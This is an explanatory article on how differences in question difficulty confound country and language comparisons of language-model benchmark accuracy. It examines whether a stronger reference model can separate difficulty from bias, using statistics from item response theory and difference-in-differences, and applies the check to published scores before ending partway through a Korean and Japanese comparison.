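# Question difficulty as a confounder in cross-country comparisons of language model accuracy, and the use of a stronger model to estimate it

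## Why country scores on different questions are hard to compare

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Researchers measure what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with accepted answers. Each question and its accepted answer form an item, and the model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Many benchmarks group their items by country or language, and a model's accuracy often varies considerably between groups. The country gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on one country's items and on another's.

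A lower score on one country's questions can mean that the questions are harder, that the model is weaker on that country, or both, and the scores alone do not separate these possibilities. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 models on 1,696 questions about everyday culture in 45 countries and regions, and reported that models do worse on North Africa, South America and the Middle East. The models may well be weaker on those regions, but the questions about Peru and Italy, for example, are different and were written by different people, so one set may be harder than the other.

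Much of the research groups questions by language rather than by country. The same comparison problem arises, but languages and countries do not correspond one to one. A Spanish-language set may mix material from several countries, and a set about India may come in a dozen languages.

### Parallel and unparallel benchmarks

A parallel benchmark uses the same items, or translations of them, for every country or language, while an unparallel benchmark uses different items for each. Some projects, such as *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, build both. Many benchmark builders avoid the parallel design, even though it looks plainly better for comparing scores.

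*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from local school, professional and licensing exams in 52 countries. It uses local exams rather than translated ones mainly because translated questions reflect the concerns of the place where they were written. In the paper's example, someone who asks a legal question in Greek probably lives under different laws from someone who asks it in Russian, and a translated American exam would test neither set of laws. Translation also introduces errors and stilted phrasing.

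Model scores depend on whether questions are written locally or translated from English. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written by native speakers about topics of local interest, along with translations of the English questions into the other 30 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o's scores on the local and translated questions differed by as much as 22 points, and which set scored higher varied by language. The order of the languages from easy to hard also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.64 between the two sets, so someone deciding which language to improve next would reach different conclusions depending on the set they used.

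Those 22 points, however, mix differences in local knowledge with differences in question difficulty. When a model does worse on the local questions, it may lack local knowledge, or the local writers may have set a harder test. Local questions are worth having because they come from local sources, but that also undermines the comparison. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that drawing on local exams rules out any exact correspondence between questions across languages.

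### Difficulty, bias and confounding

An item's difficulty is how unlikely answerers of a given ability are to get it right, and it has to be defined for a particular group of answerers. For example, a question about Estonian school grammar is easy for an Estonian teenager but nearly impossible for a well-educated Peruvian.

Model bias here means that a model is less likely to correctly answer questions about one country than equally difficult questions about another. The term does not imply prejudice, since a model that had seen little text about a country during training would show this kind of bias.

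Confounding is the mixing of two causes in one observed difference. An invented example shows how completely difficulty can pass for bias. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, and does so for both country A and country B. It has no bias at all. Country A's set happens to be 75% easy items, and country B's only 25%. Then:

- Country A's score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80%.
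- Country B's score is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60%.

The country gap is 20 points, and all of it comes from the mix. (The sets differ by 50 percentage points in their share of easy items, each easy item is worth 40 points more than a hard one, and half of 40 is 20.)

Country B could also score 60% with the same mix of questions as country A, 75% easy and 25% hard, if the model did worse on B's questions at both difficulty levels. If it answered 70% of B's easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, B's score would be 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60%. A reader who sees only the published scores of 80% and 60% cannot tell this case from the previous one.

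| Set | Easy items in the set | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Country B, harder set, no bias | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Country B, same mix, biased model | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Confounding can also hide a bias. If A had the hard set and B the easy one, the biased model would score 60% on both, and a reader would conclude that it knows both countries equally well. Writing more questions of the same sort doesn't help, because a larger set reduces the random error in each score but doesn't change the mix of easy and hard questions.

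Bias is a serious possible explanation for differences in country scores. To hold more factors fixed, Romanou and colleagues compared exams within history, where some cover the region's own past and others cover world history. GPT-4o did better on the world history exams in every language that had both kinds, except Telugu. The researchers take this as a sign that the model lacks cultural knowledge, which is probably right. But an exam in Armenian history may also go into finer detail than a world history exam taken by the same pupils, so difficulty could still explain part of the gap.

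### How question sets come to differ in difficulty

Benchmarks that use different questions in each language most often take them from exams, and exams have different purposes. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova et al., 2025) contains school questions in eight Turkic languages. The Uzbek and Turkish questions imitate university entrance exams. Students and teachers wrote the Azerbaijani and Kazakh questions, nobody oversaw their difficulty, and the Kazakh mathematics questions stop at middle-school topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, got 96% on Kazakh mathematics, 77% on Turkish and 70% on Uzbek. Since Turkish has far more text online than Kazakh, the higher Kazakh score is more likely to reflect the syllabus than better mathematical ability in Kazakh. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions, some with images, has the same weakness on a larger scale, because education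 systems differ in exam design, curriculum and the age of the pupils.

Topic mix can do as much damage as exam level. Here are some of GPT-4o's scores on INCLUDE, by language:

| Language | Humanities and social science | Professional exams | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 87.6% | no items | 87.6% |
| Korean | 91.6% | 46.4% | 69.0% |
| Basque | no items | 64.8% | 64.8% |

GPT-4o scores almost 19 points lower in Korean than in Georgian overall, but 4 points higher in Korean in the one field the two languages share. It scores higher in Korean than in Basque overall, but 18 points lower on professional exams. These reversals show that the overall ranking depends heavily on which exams the collectors could find. They don't establish which language GPT-4o handles best, because a Korean professional exam and a Basque one may also differ in difficulty.

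The mix of topics also varies between countries when contributors choose their own. In CulturalBench, which groups questions by country or region, 38.9% of the Italian questions were about food, while contributors from Israel wrote more often about religion (23.8% of their questions). Chiu and colleagues rightly see this freedom as a strength, since a fixed list of topics would miss what people in each place find worth asking about. But it also means that a difference in accuracy between Italy and Israel is partly a difference between food and religion questions, and each country has only a few dozen questions.

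Two questions on the same topic can differ in how obscure the fact is. Hupkes and Bogoychev split each language's questions in half by how often their source Wikipedia pages were visited. Across 11 models, the average score was 24% on questions from the more visited pages and 21% on the rest. The drop is modest, but all the pages were fairly popular. The gap is wider in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of short factual answers. Models averaged 54.7 on its easy and medium questions and 38.9 on its hard ones, which concern less visible institutions, history and folklore. The mix of difficulty also varied by language. *MSQA* attributes the high Thai and Portuguese scores partly to easier subsets, and the lower Japanese scores to more questions on deep history and belief systems.

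Contributors' effort is harder to document. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages in MultiLoKo, ahead of many languages with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked less complex questions. They did not analyze the questions in detail, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. Every writer was told to write challenging questions, and people interpret such an instruction differently.

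Multiple-choice scores also depend on the number of answer options, which can differ between languages. In *EXAMS* (2020), a collection of high-school exam questions in 16 languages, the Spanish items have 3.2 options on average and the Turkish items 4.4. Blind guessing would therefore score about 32% in Spanish and 23% in Turkish. Many test builders now trim every item to four options, as Romanou and colleagues did. The number of options also affects models that score well above chance. When *SEABED* (2026), a Southeast Asian test of reasoning about audio, cut the options from ten to four, every model's score rose, by 9.9 points for the strongest and by up to 18.5 for weaker ones.

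Finally, some accepted answers are wrong. Isbarov and colleagues had native speakers check samples of their questions, and in languages such as Azerbaijani, where a community had written the items, about 10% were invalid or had an incorrect answer. They ran their experiments on a smaller, hand-verified set. If one item in ten is marked with a wrong answer, a model that knew everything would score about 90%. Wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model loses items it would otherwise have got right, while a model that guesses among four options still has a one-in-four chance. This difference matters for any attempt to correct one model's scores with another's.

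### A warning from benchmark builders

Some benchmark developers tell readers not to make this comparison. The most explicit warning is in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency in 30 languages. In its grammar task, a model judges whether a sentence contains an error. The paper states that the scores are for comparison within a language, not across languages.

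Their reasons follow from how they made the items. For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences meant to trip up language models, mostly using grammar that English lacks, such as the cases that Czech verbs require or the classifiers that Khmer uses in counting clothes. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five chosen models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it, and the team kept 100 of the 110 to 140 remaining sentences in each language, favoring the hardest. Each of the 30 sets is therefore as hard as the linguists could make it, but there is no reason to think the sets are equally hard. The team could not have adjusted them to a common level, because there is no language-independent scale of grammatical difficulty. They say a lower score in one language need not mean that the language is harder, "only that its items are different".

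Burkert and colleagues add that models really are less proficient in some languages than in others, which makes the problem worse. Differences in grammar scores between languages therefore mix differences in item difficulty with differences in model ability. They accept using the scores to find the best model for a given language or to follow one language across successive models. For comparisons between languages, they point to their translation task, which always starts from the same 100 English sentences.

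Other studies have reached the same view from different data. *Apples to Apples* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, warns that equal scores on two localized exam benchmarks, such as the Indonesian and Korean ones, do not indicate comparable performance, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), four models averaged 62% on a set of English questions and 48% on a set in Indian languages. The study treats the 14-point gap as a difference between two test settings and does not attribute it to language.

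When a model scores lower on country B's questions than on country A's, country B's questions may just be harder. Rewriting the benchmark to rule this out is rarely an option, but an easier check is to compare the model being studied (the target model) with a stronger one (the reference model) on the same questions. The scores needed are often in the same table. If the reference model also does worse on country B's questions, perhaps they are harder. If it does equally well on both sets, difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the target model's gap. Both inferences are weaker if the reference model is itself biased between the two countries.

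## What a stronger model's score can and cannot identify

A short formula shows how much the comparison with a stronger model can achieve. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance 0.85 and a 90% chance 2.20. For a given model and country:

log-odds of a right answer = general ability + knowledge of the country − difficulty of the country's questions

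Knowledge here means how much better or worse the language model does on this country's questions than its general ability would suggest. The formula extends the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), a branch of statistics that estimates answerers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. The Rasch model uses only ability minus difficulty, so the formula adds the knowledge term to account for bias.

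Now subtract a model's log-odds for country B from its log-odds for country A. General ability drops out:

country gap = (knowledge of A − knowledge of B) + (difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

The gap between the model's scores on country A's and country B's questions is the sum of the model's bias in A's favor, which is the difference in its knowledge of the two countries, and the extra difficulty of B's questions. The scores alone can't separate the two.

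The target model and the reference model answered the same questions, so the difference in difficulty is the same for both. Subtracting one gap from the other removes it:

target's gap − reference's gap = target's bias − reference's bias

The target model's accuracy gap between the two countries minus the reference model's gap is what economists call a difference-in-differences. It measures the target's bias relative to the reference's. It equals the target's own bias only if the reference has equal knowledge of both countries, because otherwise the reference's gap doesn't measure only the difference in difficulty.

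We cannot tell from the scores whether the reference is even-handed in this way. If both models' bias toward A were 0.5 higher and B's questions were 0.5 easier, every score would be the same. Extra reference models don't solve the problem, since each adds one more gap and one more unknown bias. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) reports the same result for school tests. When two groups of pupils sit a test, a uniform shift in difficulty for one group cannot be distinguished from a difference in average ability.

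Statisticians usually handle this by fixing one quantity by convention. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) fits a Rasch model to the answers of about 80 language models and sets the average question difficulty to zero. This kind of convention picks one of many solutions that fit equally well, but doesn't make it the true one.

Zhang and colleagues could control for question difficulty because they were comparing languages. They asked each model the same questions about local culture in English and in the local language, measured the difference in accuracy, and then subtracted the corresponding difference for questions with no cultural content. Each difference is measured within one set of questions, so difficulty cancels if translation leaves it unchanged. After the subtraction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and locale. This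 design can't be used to compare countries, because a question about Peruvian wedding customs becomes a different question when it is changed to ask about Italy.

The reference model also resembles a negative control in epidemiology, a comparison that should share the confounding but not the effect under study. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* advises against using the control's estimate to correct the main one, because measurement error in either distorts the result. It recommends treating the control as one piece of evidence among several, and it is sensible to treat the reference model's score the same way when interpreting accuracy gaps between countries.

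### Flat, equal and reversed reference gaps

Suppose the target model's gap is 0.8 in A's favor. The table shows the target model's bias for three possible reference gaps, under different assumptions about the reference model. Negative numbers favor B.

| Reference's gap | Target's bias if the reference is even-handed | If the reference favors A by 0.5 | If the reference favors B by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
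| Flat (0) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Equal (0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reversed (−0.4) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

When the reference model scores equally on the questions about A and B, its scores alone can't show how much of the target model's gap in favor of A is bias. The natural reading is that the two sets are equally hard and the whole gap is bias. But if the reference is itself biased toward A, the questions about A must be harder, and the target's bias is larger than its gap. If the reference is biased toward B, the questions about B must be harder, and difficulty explains some of the gap. If that bias is 0.8, the size of the target's gap, difficulty explains all of it.

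When both models score lower on country B's questions than on country A's by the same amount, the gap looks like a difference in difficulty alone. The same gap would appear if the questions were equally hard and both models were equally biased against B, which is a real concern when developers train their models on much the same web text. If both models instead favor B, its questions are even harder than the gap suggests.

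When the reference model's gap is reversed, B's questions seem easier, and the target's bias seems larger than its gap. A reference model from country B could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that answering local questions in Chinese instead of English helped Chinese-built models more than other models, by 0.79 on the log-odds scale. The difference was 0.94 for models from the United Arab Emirates answering in Arabic. Those figures concern languages, but a home advantage of that size between countries could easily reverse a gap. In the table's last row, the target would have no bias if the reference favored B by 1.2.

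If the reference has the same kind of bias as the target, but less of it, subtracting the reference's gap from the target's gives a minimum for the target's bias. If the reference has a fraction f of the target's bias, the target's bias is that difference divided by (1 − f). If the gaps are 0.8 for the target and 0.4 for the reference, half the target's gap looks like difficulty when f is zero. When f is one half, the target's bias is 0.8 and difficulty explains nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on how much strong models share the weaknesses of smaller ones, and estimating that requires evidence from outside the check.

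### Percentage points or log-odds

Even with an unbiased reference model, the answer can depend on the scale used to compare scores. For example, suppose the target model scores 70% on one country's questions and 50% on another's, while the reference model scores 90% and 80%.

| | Country A | Country B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |
| Reference | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
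| Difference | | | 10 | 0.04 |

When measured in percentage points, the stronger model's accuracy gap between countries is half as large as the target model's, and the rest of the target's gap looks like bias. When measured in log-odds, the two gaps are almost the same size, so little of the target's gap looks like bias.

Subtracting percentage points assumes that harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, which is implausible for a model near the top of the scale because it has few points left to gain on easier questions. On the log-odds scale, an increase in difficulty that takes the target from 70% to 50% takes the reference from 90% to 79%, one point below its actual score. Log-odds are therefore the better default, though language models may not follow this curve. The two scales can disagree because the reference scores higher than the target on A. They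 always agree on whether the reference's gap is flat or reversed, but they can differ on how much of the target's gap the reference's gap explains when both are in the same direction.

Economists have the same difficulty when they evaluate policies with differences-in-differences, which assumes that two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. According to the survey *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), if this assumption holds for an outcome such as income, it generally fails for its logarithm, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds on every scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes. Random assignment would satisfy that condition, but nobody assigns questions to countries at random.

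A weakness of the log-odds formula is that it gives each country's questions a single difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score more accurately, as a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty, averaged over the difficulties of the benchmark's questions. Two sets of questions with the same average difficulty can therefore affect two models differently.

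For example, suppose that all of A's questions have a difficulty of 0, while half of B's are at −2 and half at +2, so the average difficulty is equal. Suppose also that neither model is biased. A target with an ability of 0 scores 50% on both sets, while a reference with an ability of 2 scores 88% on A and 74% on B. Someone applying the check would wrongly conclude that B's questions are harder and that the target must favor B to do equally well on them.

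### Ceilings, guessing and small samples

A reference model that gets nearly everything right is a poor gauge of difficulty. The increase in difficulty that lowers the target's accuracy from 70% to 50% would lower a reference's accuracy from 99% only to 97.7%. It is easy to mistake that small drop for no change in difficulty, and so to attribute the target's drop to bias. Log-odds make the reference's gap visible but very unstable. Going from 98 right answers in 100 to 99 raises the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 67%, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. Guskey (1981), in *Comparison of a Rasch Model Scale and the Grade-Equivalent Scale*, noted that ability estimates from a reading test for Chicago schoolchildren likewise approached infinity at the extreme scores.

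Wrong answer keys limit the highest score a model can reach. Suppose that 10% of B's keys are wrong and none of A's are, and that no model matches a wrong key by luck. An unbiased reference that scores 95% on A would score 85.5% on B, and an unbiased target that scores 60% on A would score 54% on B. The gap in log-odds would be 1.17 for the reference and 0.25 for the target, almost a fivefold difference, so the check would again falsely suggest that the target favors B.

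Multiple-choice questions also have a floor, because a model can guess. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and rescales the rest. With four options, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. In the earlier example, the target's corrected scores are 60% and 33%, and the reference's are 87% and 73%. The gaps in log-odds become 1.10 and 0.86, which leaves 0.24 unexplained instead of 0.04, so more than a fifth of the target's gap now looks like bias.

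Whether the correction is right depends on how models guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, not 25%. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit a version of IRT that estimates a separate floor, c, for each question. The chance of a right answer is then c + (1 − c) × the chance without guessing. Zhang and colleagues take a simpler precaution and drop any model that scores 35% or less on any of their question sets.

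If the number of options differs between countries, ignoring guessing can create an apparent bias. Suppose country A's questions have three options and country B's have five, and the target model can answer 40% of each set without guessing. If it guesses at random on the rest, it scores 60% on A and 52% on B. A reference model that can answer 90% of each set without guessing scores about 93% and 92%. The gap is 8 points for the target and about 1 for the reference, a difference that looks like clear bias in the target.

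Random error is often a larger problem. The difference-in-differences combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 100 questions per country, and treating all answers as independent, the 10-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 27 points. In log-odds, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.51. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 280 questions per country. With CulturalBench's average of about 38 questions per country, it would be nearly 14 points.

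Assuming independence somewhat overstates the error, since both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.4 would reduce the 8-point error to between 6 and 7 points. Calculating the smaller error requires each model's answers to individual questions, which many benchmark papers don't publish.

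### Matching question by question

With individual answers, an analyst can also run a finer check by grouping questions by how hard they were for the reference model and comparing the target's accuracy on A and B within each group. This helps when the sets differ in their spread of difficulty, because it compares questions of similar difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* uses several reference models and rates each question by the share of models other than the target that answered it correctly. The target's own answer would otherwise help define the groups in which the target is then tested.

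The simplest grouping uses a single answer from a single reference, and it works badly. Recall the invented case in which 75% of A's questions are easy but only 25% of B's, and an unbiased target answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. Add an unbiased reference that answers 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. If the two models' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the target's scores are:

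| Questions | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Reference right | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Reference wrong | 63% | 52% | 11 points |

Matching on the stronger model's answers removes very little of the accuracy gap. The gap still averages about 18 points across the two groups, although difficulty accounts for all of it. The stronger model also answers most hard questions correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a question is easy. Among the questions it answered correctly, 80% of A's are easy, compared with only 31% of B's.

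This is a general problem in statistics. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder leaves part of the confounding behind, which leads researchers to report effects that don't exist. The rate of false findings was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, in some cases approaching 100%. Adding more questions makes an analyst more confident in the leftover gap without shrinking it. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* shows that error in measuring a confounder can push an estimate in either direction, so the leftover confounding need not exaggerate the bias. If B's questions were easier, for example, poor matching would hide part of any bias against B.

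Sun and colleagues run each model up to 32 times on a question, which makes the measure of difficulty less noisy by separating questions the model always gets right from those it gets right by luck. But repetition can't remove the reference model's own bias. If the reference does worse on questions about B than on equally hard questions about A, then questions about B with the same reference score as questions about A are actually easier. Comparing the target's accuracy on these questions makes its bias look smaller than it is.

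Matching also assumes that a single number can describe difficulty. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* describes the same problem for people. Two examinees can get the same total score with strengths in different skills, so it can be a mistake to treat them as equals. Similarly, one question may be hard because it takes several steps of reasoning, and another because it asks for an obscure fact. If the reference is much better than the target at reasoning but only slightly better at recalling facts, a set about B that requires a lot of reasoning will be hard for the target but not for the reference. The result will look like bias against B, even though the target may be good at recalling facts about B.

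### Parallels in educational testing

Test developers have long faced the same problem with people. If two tests have no questions in common, developers can link them through people who take both, a method called common-person equating. When the same people do worse on the second test, it is probably harder. Masters (1985), in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, linked 14 forms of a reading test that shared no questions, once using the people's abilities and once using the items' difficulties, and got practically the same results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a similar approach to put AI benchmarks and models on a single scale.

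The stronger model in this check corresponds to a person who sits both tests when two tests are equated. *Equating and linking tests*, a help page for the Rasch program Winsteps, recommends at least five such people, but the check often uses only one model. More seriously, forms of a reading test all measure reading, so a pupil's ability should be the same on each. Questions about Peru and Italy measure different knowledge, so the stronger model's ability may differ between them.

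A closer parallel is the way developers sometimes link tests in two languages through bilingual examinees. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025) explains that this design assumes the bilinguals are about equally proficient in both languages. Using a stronger model as the reference similarly assumes that it knows both countries equally well. Examiners can test a bilingual pupil's proficiency separately, but the tests available for a language model's knowledge of two countries are mostly the benchmarks whose difficulty is in question.

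The choice of link can change which course looks harder. Badham, Meadows and Baird (2025), in *Construct comparability and the limits of post hoc modeling*, compared English, Spanish and Chinese literature courses in the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, where each language has its own exam content. They linked the courses first through students' results in all popular subjects, then through subjects that require similar kinds of argument, and finally through about 3,200 bilingual students who took literature courses in two languages. Each link gave a different order of difficulty. At the top grade, Chinese courses looked harder than Spanish ones under the first link but easier under the second, which left out mathematics and science. Students of Chinese were apparently stronger in those two subjects, which made their literature courses look hard under the first link. A reference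 model that is excellent at mathematics and programming may give a similarly misleading estimate of the difficulty of questions on a country's folklore.

Test developers check individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. They typically match people from the two groups by total score and compare their answers to one question. The question-by-question check reverses this by matching questions from two countries and comparing one model's answers to them. Winsteps' *DIF* page calls this kind of analysis differential person functioning.

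DIF analysis can miss bias that affects a whole test, a well-known limitation. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* points out that matching on total score assumes that questions favoring one group cancel out those favoring the other. If every question is unfair to the same group, that group's total scores are too low, and matching on them hides the unfairness. *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (2021) makes this point in its title. The stronger-model check has the same limitation when the reference model is weaker on everything about country B. Its difficulty ratings then include the bias, so a target model with the same weakness looks fair.

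Bechger and colleagues use a small invented example to show how much can depend on an assumption that the data can't test. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school take the same three arithmetic questions. Two questions keep the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, while the third shifts relative to them. An analyst can assume either that the pair is equally hard for both groups or that the third question is. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of one group passes in the first and only about 10% in the second. They conclude that the choice has to be based on knowledge of the subject matter.

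### Whether difficulty and bias are separate causes

Many questions are hard for language models because people have written little about the country. The same lack of text also makes the model biased, so it may be meaningless to ask how much of the accuracy gap comes from difficulty and how much from bias. All of these methods treat the two as separate, so adjusting for difficulty could remove the bias that the analyst wanted to measure. Similarly, adjusting the pay gap between men and women for job grade removes any part of the gap caused by discrimination in promotion.

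*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many communities, gives this objection some support. It statistically separates the language models' ability from the riddles' difficulty. Language accounts for about 24% of the variation in difficulty, and community within a language for another 13%. Accuracy is also related to how well resourced a language is, even after adjusting for features of the riddles. Some of what the analysis counts as difficulty is therefore probably due to a shortage of text in the language.

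The best reply is to specify for whom a question is difficult. *DARE* (2026), a study of software repair by AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by the share of agents that fail it. For questions about a country, one could instead use the share of adults living there who answer incorrectly. A question about how to greet an elder may be easy for almost every resident but hard for a model trained on little text about the country. A question about a tariff law of the 1920s may be hard for both. By this definition, the model's error on the greeting question reflects bias and its error on the tariff question reflects difficulty, so the two causes can be distinguished, at least in principle.

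Another approach is to rate what a question demands without looking at which people or models answer it correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with scales from 0 to 5, including several for knowledge, that apply to questions from any test. But a rater must still decide whether something that everyone in Bolivia knows, and few people elsewhere do, counts as common or specialist knowledge, which leaves much of the original dispute about difficulty unresolved.

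For some purposes, the cause of a low score doesn't matter. Burkert and colleagues point out that if a model scores lower on Japanese than on Spanish in their translation task, its users lose more meaning in Japanese, whether the cause is the model or the distance between the languages. Similarly, someone choosing a model for use in country B can use its score for that country without knowing the cause, as long as the test questions resemble the ones they will ask.

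A developer deciding whether to collect more text about country B needs to know what causes the accuracy gap. More text may close a gap caused by missing knowledge, but it will do little about one caused by trickier questions. The stronger-model check can't distinguish the two by itself, because a shortage of text that hurts both models equally shows up as difficulty.

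## The comparison applied to published benchmark scores

Researchers seldom use the stronger-model check openly, but *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) does. The study tested eight language models on five countries. In one test, the researchers took sentences about a country's customs from a web-mined collection, hid the country's name and asked the model to supply it. The sentences differ by country, and some make the country easier to guess than others. A sentence about Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine, clearly refers to India, while one about people who spend a lot on clothes every year was meant to be about Americans but fits many countries.

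The researchers therefore warned against comparing countries directly. Instead, they treated the scores of GPT-4, generally the strongest model in the study, as "a rough estimate of the dataset difficulty". They concluded that models do worst on Iran or Kenya even after allowing for difficulty. These are the scores of GPT-4 and its predecessor when asked in English:

| Model | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
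|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 78% | 96% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 62% | 45% |

Subtracting the gaps gives only mixed support for that conclusion. Between the United States and Kenya, GPT-3.5's gap is 26 points and GPT-4's is 25, or 1.07 and 1.05 in log-odds. By this check, the Kenyan sentences are harder, and GPT-3.5 has no extra weakness on Kenya. Only two of the other seven models have a larger gap than GPT-4 between these countries. If India is the comparison instead, GPT-3.5's gap is 62 points and GPT-4's is 45, which leaves 17 points that difficulty doesn't explain. With roughly 140 sentences per country, each of these differences between gaps has a standard error of about 8 points.

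Another test in the same study gives reason to doubt GPT-4 as a measure of question difficulty. Shen and colleagues asked the same questions about each country, such as which side of a car the driver sits on. GPT-4 scored between 81% and 85% on the United States, China and India, but only 53% on Kenya and 44% on Iran, lower than GPT-3.5 on both. The correct answers vary by country, so some difference in difficulty may remain, but the size of the drop suggests that GPT-4 is much weaker on Iran and Kenya. Its low score on the Kenyan sentences would partly reflect that weakness, and subtracting it would hide the same weakness in GPT-3.5. The researchers' conclusion about Iran and Kenya is probably right, but the shared questions support it better than the GPT-4 adjustment does.

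*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* is more cautious about its English and Indian-language questions and states that isolating the effect of language would require a matched, translated benchmark.

### How hard MSQA's questions are

*MSQA* is suitable for the check because it reports scores for 21 models and comments on which of its subsets are easier. Its July 2026 version has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, with about 150 each in English and Chinese and 80 to 95 in each of the others. The questions are grouped by language rather than country, so the Portuguese group, for example, covers both Portugal and Brazil.

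Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as encyclopedias, legal databases and folklore websites. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, and reviewers looked for one or two further sources to confirm it. Some errors probably remain. For example, one of the paper's sample questions asks when Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, and the reference answer is 1916 when it should be 1815.

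Easy questions cover widely shared cultural knowledge, medium ones cover regional or community customs, and hard ones cover obscure facts. The paper links high Thai and Portuguese scores to easier questions, and low Japanese scores to more questions about history and belief.

The scores only partly fit this account. Averaged over the 21 models, Portuguese has the highest score (53.7) and Japanese the lowest (26.7), as the paper's explanation would predict. But Thai averages 36.9, ninth of the 11 languages, so it has no high score for easier questions to explain. If the Thai questions are easier, models are even weaker in Thai than their scores suggest.

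The explanation for Japanese is also doubtful. Questions on beliefs and values are among the easier questions for most models. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model in the study, scores 71.4 on them and 68.7 overall, while Qwen3-Next, one of the weakest, scores 33.7 and 26.3. Both score close to their overall averages on history. A larger share of history and belief questions therefore should not lower the Japanese score much. The Japanese questions may still be more obscure than questions on the same topics in other languages.

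Reweighting each language's score to a common mix of easy, medium and hard questions would be the natural test of the paper's account, but *MSQA* does not publish the share of each tier in each language. It does publish averages of 54.7 for easy and medium questions and 38.9 for hard ones, which give a rough limit on how much the mix could explain. If every Japanese question were hard and no Portuguese question were, the mix would account for 15.8 points of the 27-point gap between them. If half the Japanese questions and a fifth of the Portuguese ones were hard, it would account for fewer than 5.

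This limit is approximate because the tier averages come from only eight models and combine easy with medium questions, and because questions within a tier can differ in difficulty. Still, the tier mix alone is unlikely to explain why Japanese scores are so low.

### Korean and Japanese compared with English

Suppose the target is Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the reference is Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. Both score lower in Korean and Japanese than in English, but by very different amounts:

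| Comparison | Qwen3-Next's scores | Gemini's scores | Qwen3-Next's gap | Gemini's gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Korean, points | 39.8 and 14.1 | 74.9 and 73.9 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 24.7 |
| English and Korean, log-odds | | | 1.39 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| English and Japanese, points | 39.8 and 10.2 | 74.9 and 52.8 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 7.5 |
| English and Japanese, log-odds | | | 1.76 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

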